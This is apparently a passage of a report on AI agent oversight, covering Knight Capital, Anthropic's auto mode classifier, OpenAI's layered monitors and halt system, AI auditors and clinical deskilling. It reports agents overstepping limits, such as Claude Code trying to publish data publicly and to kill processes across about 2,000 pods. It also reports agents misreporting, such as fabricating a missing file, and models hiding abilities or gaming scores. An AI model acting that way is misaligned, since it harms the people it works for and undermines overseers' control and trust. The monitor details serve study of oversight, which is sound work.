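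When a single bad action does permanent harm, even a fast alert comes too late to prevent it, and monitoring can only prevent the next one. Anthropic gives examples from inside the company. In one, Claude Code tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. Staff could have deleted the report within a minute of an alert, but not the copies other people might have made by then. In another, the agent attempted to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. The number of bad actions per hour is a poor measure of the harm from a mistake on that scale. In both cases, the auto mode classifier blocked the action before it ran.

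An action may also be reversible only for a limited time. If the shop keeps deleted customer records for 30 days but checks the deletion log only once a quarter, most mistaken deletions will be permanent by the time anyone finds them. The period for undoing an action has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake.

A shop can make monitoring safer by holding every approved refund for 24 hours before sending the money. If someone investigates the alerts each morning, the shop can cancel many bad refunds before it loses money on them. Customers wait an extra day, but a clerk doesn't have to approve a thousand requests.

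An agent's actions are harder to reverse when their effects reach other organisations. Reid and colleagues point out that a company controls only its own agents. It can switch off an agent that placed a wrong order with a supplier, but the supplier's agents may already have bought the materials.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US financial regulator, the SEC, describes how this happened, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The software involved no AI, but it acted faster than anyone could approve its actions, and Knight relied heavily on people noticing problems afterwards.

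Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In the days before the loss, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new kind of order carried a signal that switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that tracked how much of the order was complete and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

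The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight staff between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30. The emails named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC doesn't say how many similar emails staff received on an ordinary day. If they received dozens every morning, ignoring them may have been a sensible habit until then.

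Once the market opened, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault continued.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up in a holding account as soon as trading began. Their main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the account's limit, so staff had to know it already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell which one these trades came from.

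Nobody had written down when to disconnect a faulty router, so the technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

The holding account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. If the unwanted positions had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at the limit would probably have prevented nearly all the loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

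The harm could not be undone for everyone affected. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10 percent, so other investors traded at prices distorted by the fault.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to fix the underlying weakness. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

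### How OpenAI monitors its own models

AI companies now monitor agents that can do serious damage inside their own networks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. Anything suspicious goes to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, the available record of its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers before any human response: the detectors, an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

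Until August, OpenAI concentrated the monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, including its internal coding agents and most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with models at least as capable as one called Sol. For the more powerful Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. AI is supposed to monitor all activity in those categories, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work itself.

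The August account gives no figure for the share that a person reads, which is presumably tiny. If each of the four layers passed on one item in ten, people would see one in 10,000. If each layer also passed on 90 percent of the bad items it received, 66 percent of all bad items would reach a person. (Both rates are invented.)

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something concerning. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

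OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes the system that carries out the stop. It connects every research job in which a model generates output, and it can halt that output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. If the alert and the human assessment each took their full half-hour, the model would run for an hour and 35 seconds, and the halt would account for less than 1 percent of the delay. An agent taking 200 actions an hour would take about 202 in that time. Faster detection and assessment would therefore help far more than a faster halt, although OpenAI may have shortened those steps since August, and staff can act before the deadline.

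OpenAI's rule for uncertain cases is better than Knight's. Knight's router kept trading while staff investigated, whereas at OpenAI the activity should stop if staff are still unsure after half an hour. Model output also stops if the Control Room itself fails. At the Shanghai hospital, by contrast, a prescription goes ahead if the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds.

OpenAI's training jobs stop automatically, before anyone reviews the alert, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November safety measures. An automatic stop suits this case because training is meant to run offline, so there is little reason to let the job continue while someone checks.

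OpenAI combines monitoring with training for better behaviour, restricted environments and safeguards that block actions, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Like other seeded-error tests, these cover only the kinds of failure that are already known.

### Harm found in flagged sessions

Monitoring records can also show how much harm an oversight arrangement lets through. For example, Anthropic compared flagged Claude Code sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

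The severity scale ran from 0, for overwriting a restorable scratch file, to 10, for leaking a company's entire source code. The percentages count harm of at least 7. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

In the manual sessions, a user had presumably approved most of these harmful actions, or had written a rule that allowed them. But because the percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had picked out as suspicious, they may not even show which mode causes more harm:

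| Invented example | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Serious harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 72 |

In this example, auto mode has the lower percentage but the higher number of harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged, and the flagging rates could easily differ. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do something suspicious. If the systems also flag actions that the classifier then blocks, some flagged auto mode sessions will have involved no harm.

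Neither group is typical of all users, since a bank with confidential code may be less likely than a hobbyist to let Anthropic use its data. If users with riskier work chose manual approval, auto mode would look safer than it is. Auto mode's users may also have run longer sessions in which the agent did more, and that would make auto mode look less safe.

Anthropic could estimate the rate across all sessions by grading a random sample of them, flagged or not. It would have to assign users to the two modes at random to find out whether auto mode itself reduces harm.

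### Logs that nobody reads

A log is easy to keep but takes a great deal of time to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a hack involving AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files on a message board that nobody had authorised.

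A million tokens is around 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If every transcript were that long, one person would need more than thirty years to read them all once. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse them.

METR warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable and might have made errors that nobody caught. One model often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Claude Code's auto mode classifier avoids one source of this problem because it never receives the agent's explanations, but an investigator who wants to know why an agent did something can't ignore those explanations.

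Hall and Thompson also tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had labelled. With the false alarm rate set at 5 percent, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task's scoring, and about 80 percent of cases in which a model hid its abilities. But bad behaviour may be rare in practice, and then most flags would be false alarms. If ten of a company's 10,000 weekly transcripts were bad, an auditor with an 80 percent catch rate would flag eight of them along with about 500 good ones. Checking each flag for ten minutes would take about 85 hours a week.

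A company without enough people for that will develop a backlog. If 30 alerts arrive each working day and staff read 20, starting with the oldest, an alert that arrives after 100 days will go unread for 50 working days, or ten weeks. An agent that takes one bad action an hour, day and night, would take 1,680 in that time. Reading the newest alerts first would shorten the wait for most new problems but leave the old ones unread indefinitely.

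A backlog of alerts is easier to ignore than a backlog of refund requests, because nobody outside the company is waiting for an employee to read an alert. A manager can also clear the backlog by closing old alerts in bulk, or by raising the threshold so that fewer arrive. Staff who have seen hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss new alerts out of habit.

When nobody reads the logs or alerts, the company learns about mistakes mainly from complaints, which come from only some of the people affected. Suppose 18 of the refund agent's 20 bad decisions each day are payments to people with no claim, and two are refusals of valid claims. If one of the two wrongly refused customers complains and nobody reports an undeserved refund, the manager hears of one mistake a day, always a wrongful refusal. The manager may then make the agent more generous, which would increase the number of bad payments.

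The shop can test the whole arrangement by putting a harmless fake incident in the log and timing how long someone takes to notice it and stop the agent. Knight, for example, could have sent one "Power Peg disabled" email as a test and checked whether anyone called.

### Patterns that no single approval shows

Supporters of monitoring can reply that it catches problems even an attentive approver would miss. A clerk reviewing one $45 refund with a valid receipt has no reason to object, but someone looking at a month of refunds may find forty such claims from the same address.

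The Knight case supports this reply. Approving the router's orders one by one would have been useless as well as impossibly slow, because each was an ordinary instruction to buy or sell shares that a person would probably have approved. The mistake was visible only in the total, because the router kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, a simple check mentioned in the SEC's order, could have exposed the mistake.

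Monitoring can also find failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so tests of only short tasks could easily have missed them.

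Monitoring also does not have to depend on complaints. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to search real conversations for subtle signs that a user had not been helped. The models could identify bad behaviour even when users did not know anything was wrong. A person approving each answer would have to notice the problem from that answer alone.

But a pattern takes several cases to appear. If the shop becomes suspicious at the tenth claim from the same address, it has already paid $450, which it can afford. A hospital whose agent was sending patients' files to the wrong people could not accept ten leaks before it noticed the problem.

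## Whether lighter oversight is erosion or justified trust

A shop that stops approving every refund and reads a sample instead may be neglecting its duty, or it may be responding sensibly to an agent that has improved. People who call such a move erosion can set out their argument in four premises:

1. As a system errs less, attention to it pays less.
2. The volume of work grows faster than the capacity to review it.
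3. The check keeps its name and legal weight while its content shrinks.
4. Lighter forms of oversight reveal less about their own misses.

Oversight can drift towards nominal approval without anyone deciding that it should. Reviewers may look less closely because they are busy and rarely find anything. Outsiders may not notice because the check still has its old name, and the organisation may not notice because its records contain few misses.

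### Testing the premises

If the stakes stay the same, checking each item is worth less as errors become rarer. The value of a check is the error rate times the reviewer's catch rate times the cost of an error. Suppose 2 percent of refunds are bad, the clerk catches 90 percent of those, and each bad refund costs the shop $200. Checking a request then saves $3.60 on average. Six minutes of the clerk's time at $20 an hour costs $2, so full review is worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 0.2 percent, checking saves only 36 cents. But if the shop then lets the more accurate agent issue refunds of $2,000, checking saves $3.60 again.

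There is good evidence that many people look less closely at a reliable system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Anthropic's testers likewise refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

There is less evidence on whether organisations raise the stakes as their agents improve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents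 more freedom. Complex tasks aren't always dangerous, but the figures provide little evidence that people oversee the hardest work most closely.

The premise about volume is also empirical, and it holds only in some places. Patent offices and software teams have received more work than they can review properly, whereas Utah's judges could probably have found time to read their warrants. Growth can also be very uneven. Claude Code works in stretches that end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In late 2025 the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Most users therefore had no more to follow at a time than before, but a few had far more.

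The premise about names fits cases where oversight decays. Utah's judges and Cigna's doctors read very little before giving approvals that carried full legal force. Bainbridge saw a similar problem in process plants, where managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, although "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Loose vocabulary makes such decay easier. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises earlier work on human oversight for failing to define "oversight" and "control" or to distinguish them. The premise doesn't fit an announced reduction in oversight, such as Anthropic's switch to a classifier, because the organisation says openly that the check has changed.

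The claim that lighter oversight reveals less about its misses is the weakest of the four. It is true when lighter oversight is compared with full review, but not always when two lighter forms are compared. If 20 of a day's 1,000 refunds are bad, a clerk who skims them all and refuses four of the bad ones leaves a record of only four errors. A colleague who carefully reads 50 refunds chosen at random finds one bad one on average, which correctly implies about 20 in the whole day. The sample reveals more even though it is the lighter form of oversight. Misses stay hidden when nobody re-examines any of the items that the check let through, which can happen under any form of oversight.

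The system can also hide its own failures. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller may compensate for a developing fault, so the operator sees no trend until the fault is beyond control. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in AI agents. Because developers train models partly on human feedback, a tired overseer's quick approvals could reward an agent for confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues also cite work in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not obtain. Such a loop would make erosion worse than the four premises imply, but the full loop is still a hypothesis.

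The argument therefore describes a real tendency, but one that an organisation can interrupt. An organisation that regularly plants errors, or rereads a random sample of what it approved, would notice if its reviewers began to catch fewer errors. The decline can also result from a deliberate decision, as at U.S. Bank, where managers chose to stop the test that revealed the misses.

### Experienced users who approve less and interrupt more

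The main evidence for justified trust comes from the same February study. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20 percent of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions.

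Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users would be unlikely to interrupt more often if they had stopped paying attention, so the figures are good evidence that many people who stop approving each action still watch at least some of the work.

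The rise in interruptions doesn't show that anyone became more vigilant. Suppose that all sessions have the same number of turns, and that users always interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve each action and 21 percent when they don't. If the share of auto-approved sessions rises from 20 to 40 percent, the overall interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 percent, even though nobody watches more closely in either mode. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals.

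The interruption rate also doesn't measure the share of dangerous actions that users catch. Suppose the agent does something dangerous in 100 of 10,000 turns, and users interrupt 900 turns in all. The interruption rate is 9% whether those 900 turns include all of the dangerous ones or none.

| Invented example | Dangerous turns interrupted, of 100 | Other turns interrupted, of 9,900 | Interruption rate |
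|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive users | 90 | 810 | 9% |
| Users who interrupt regardless of danger | 9 | 891 | 9% |

Both groups match the published figure, but the first stops ten times as many dangerous turns. People often interrupt to give feedback or change direction, just as they often reject a plan because it would build the wrong thing. An interruption may also come too late, since an agent can delete a folder in less time than a person takes to read the command.

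The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The study included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so to reach 750 sessions by February they had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the beginning to let the agent run. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may reflect people gradually changing the settings to match their preferences.

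Anthropic's internal figures come closer to measuring whether the trust was deserved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by the company's staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That is consistent with justified trust, but a task can succeed and still involve a dangerous shortcut. Anthropic also treats both fewer interventions by its staff and more interruptions by experienced customers as good signs. Each interpretation is plausible, but if a rise and a fall both count as reassuring, the frequency of intervention can't settle whether the trust is justified.

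The risk figures have similar limits. Anthropic found that 73 percent of actions on its public interface appeared to involve a human in some way, and that only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand. The 73 percent may also include actions by people who approve everything.

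GitHub reviews provide a slightly sharper test. If reviewers were learning how good each coding agent was, their approval rates should rise more for some agents than for others. Yu and colleagues looked at reviewers who had dealt with several agents and found that approval rates rose by similar amounts for three of them, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. This suggests a general change in the reviewers, which is consistent with habituation. But developers updated all of these agents during 2025, so similar improvements in the agents could also explain the rises, and the comparison includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

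Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The February data support this only weakly, because they don't include a catch rate. The later experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence, since it measured how little such approvals caught. Anthropic wants regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, which is sensible, but most of the testers did not intervene even though they were in a position to do so.

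### Can people take back a task they have handed over?

Reducing oversight is less risky if the organisation can restore it later. Bainbridge's point about fading skills suggests this may be hard, since an experienced operator may lose their skill after years of only watching a machine. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.

Operators who take over also need to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never learn those skills. She concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice.

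The paper reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiment, and its examples involve machines that people may be unable to pause. The task is easier at a refund desk because the shop can stop the agent, let requests queue and give the clerks a week to relearn the policy. A hospital that uses an agent for admissions has less time for that.

Colonoscopy provides a more direct test. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark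 possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres then used it on some days but not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from about three months before its introduction and three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
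| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused this, a hospital whose software failed could be worse off than before it bought the software.

The design does not rule out other causes. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its national screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), argues that the heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

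The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but not for workload, and had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. They therefore can't distinguish a loss of skill from a shortage of time. The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than they had without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials usually find that AI raises detection, so either the loss of skill outweighed the software's help, or something else lowered detection in all the examinations. Rates also fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, as they would if chance had inflated those initial rates.

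In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result more favourably, as what they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. The letter recommends auditing doctors' results with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of practice with the AI off. However, the Polish doctors already worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations. If the decline was real and the AI caused it, regular unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it. In a reply to this letter and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

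The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling from AI only in the Polish study. A larger Norwegian trial has since looked for deskilling and did not find it. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

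| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, deskilling would be less of an obstacle to reversing a step-down in oversight.

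The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, though. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The AI didn't improve their results either, so they may have relied on it too little to lose anything. The inexperienced doctors gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did very few examinations in the final phase.

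In a three-year Japanese study, doctors' detection without AI did not decline, but *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the results, notes that they found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The study was observational, so it does not prove this. But a check can catch more errors in total while missing more of the serious ones, and an organisation that records only the total would count this as an improvement.

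### What critics and developers propose

Some critics think that requiring people to oversee flawed systems can itself do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He argued that the policies can then legitimise systems that an agency should not have adopted, because officials can answer every objection to a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

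Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. Green's diagnosis has good support from research on how people use algorithmic advice, and the Polish job centres and Cigna's denials fit it well. There is much less evidence for the remedy. An agency could treat the justification as another form to fill in, and public review needs people with the time and knowledge to challenge the agency's case. Still, requiring evidence before adoption would expose a nominal check earlier than a rule that only requires a human to be involved.

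In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators misunderstood the plant's condition partly because of that light, and much of the blame fell on them.

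Case studies like this show that blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often it does. They matter for lighter oversight because item-by-item approval puts a person's name on every decision. If the refund clerk approves 1,000 requests at 29 seconds each, a manager can blame the clerk for any bad one. If the shop openly adopts a filter instead, responsibility for the refunds the clerk doesn't see moves to whoever chose the threshold, who had far more control over the result. Lighter oversight can therefore be fairer to the overseer even when it catches no more errors.

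Mitchell and colleagues want to keep the human overseer and make the job possible. They propose adding friction at important moments, for example by asking the overseer to record a decision before seeing the agent's, or to say what evidence would change their mind. They also recommend rotating people between tasks, enforcing breaks, and planting known errors. Overseers who miss these errors may be given a break or retraining. The person approving an action should not benefit from its approval. Users of coding agents rarely meet that condition, since they want the task finished.

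The evidence for these proposals is uneven. Seeded errors have the best support, from years of airport data. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it, but airports largely avoid this problem by telling screeners at once that an image was a test. Research on decision aids suggests that some kinds of friction reduce over-reliance, but Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that use them. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation but have not tested it, and each newcomer needs time to understand what is going on, as Bainbridge's operators did. Mitchell and colleagues also admit that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

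Friction also takes time. If the refund clerk needs 20 seconds to write down a view, doing so for all 1,000 requests adds five and a half hours to the day, while doing so for only the 50 that the filter flags adds 17 minutes. Supporting the overseer may therefore depend on a step-down to reviewing fewer items.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that better-aligned agents will make overseers unnecessary. They argue that safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on users' approval can't remove the need for it if users approve whatever sounds fluent. The second argument is a good reason not to treat approval as proof of safety, though it doesn't show that a person must give the approval.

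Several developers have replaced routine human approval with AI review. The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave the same dangerous commands to people and to its classifier. The classifier stopped far more of them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks. It also reports that only about 7 percent of chats that use the classifier interrupt the user, partly because a blocked agent can often find a safer way to continue. These figures measure how often users are interrupted, not how many dangerous actions the classifier lets through.

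Bainbridge's paper supports both sides of this dispute. She called it impossible for a person to check each of a computer's decisions in real time when the computer was installed because it decides better than that person. But she also asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. A second AI reviewer would need checking too, and two similar models may miss the same things. At some point a person has to examine a sample of what the reviewers passed, with enough time to disagree.

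### When a step-down is justified

An organisation can justify lighter oversight if it has measured the catch rate, limited the harm from what the new check misses, and set a condition for returning to the previous level of oversight.

A shop that replaces review of every refund request with review of flagged ones should compare the two arrangements as people actually perform them, not as the policy describes them. If tests with deliberately planted errors show that the refund clerk stops 4 of the day's 20 bad refunds by skimming every request and 10 by reviewing flagged ones, this comparison favors the filter, provided that it doesn't miss more of the expensive errors. The shop should therefore measure catch rates separately for errors of different severity, and repeat the measurement when the agent or its work changes.

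The limit on harm has to hold on the agent's worst day as well as an average one. The filter flags every refund above $200, so the ten bad refunds that get through on a normal day cost at most $2,000. If a fault made the agent pay $200 on each of the 950 requests that nobody reads, the shop would lose $190,000. The shop normally refunds about $60,000 a day, so it could automatically stop the agent when the day's refunds reach $70,000, until someone investigates. For harm that money can't repair, such as a leaked medical file, the shop would need to keep having a person or an automated check review each action beforehand, or deny the agent access.

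The trigger for going back should be a number that the shop chooses in advance. Factories use switching rules of this kind, but Utah's contract has none. Suppose the clerks spend five hours a day carefully reading 50 randomly chosen unflagged refunds, or 250 in a working week. If the filter works as expected, they will find about two bad ones a week. The shop could go back whenever they find six or more in a week, which would happen by chance in about one week in fifty. If the number of missed refunds tripled, the clerks would find at least six in about three weeks out of five, and the chance of this happening at least once within three weeks would be about 94 percent. These odds assume that the clerks recognise every bad refund they read.

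Lighter oversight also has to be reversible. A shop that has cut its staff won't have the 100 staff hours a day that full review takes. It could instead pause the agent and let requests wait, or let the agent handle only the simplest ones. The clerks who take over will need recent practice, and the shop should rehearse the change.

The same questions apply to an organisation that keeps heavier oversight. Item-by-item approval is no better justified than a filter when the catch rates of both are unknown, and it takes more of people's time.

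Anthropic's change of default does well on the first part of the test, since the company measured both checks on the same commands. The limit on harm depends largely on what each user lets the agent access. A mistake on a disposable test machine does little harm, while one in a live customer database could be permanent. Someone who turns on full auto-approval after fifty good sessions, with no restrictions and no plan to check, meets none of the three conditions. The agent may well deserve that trust, but the user has no reliable way to find out if that changes.
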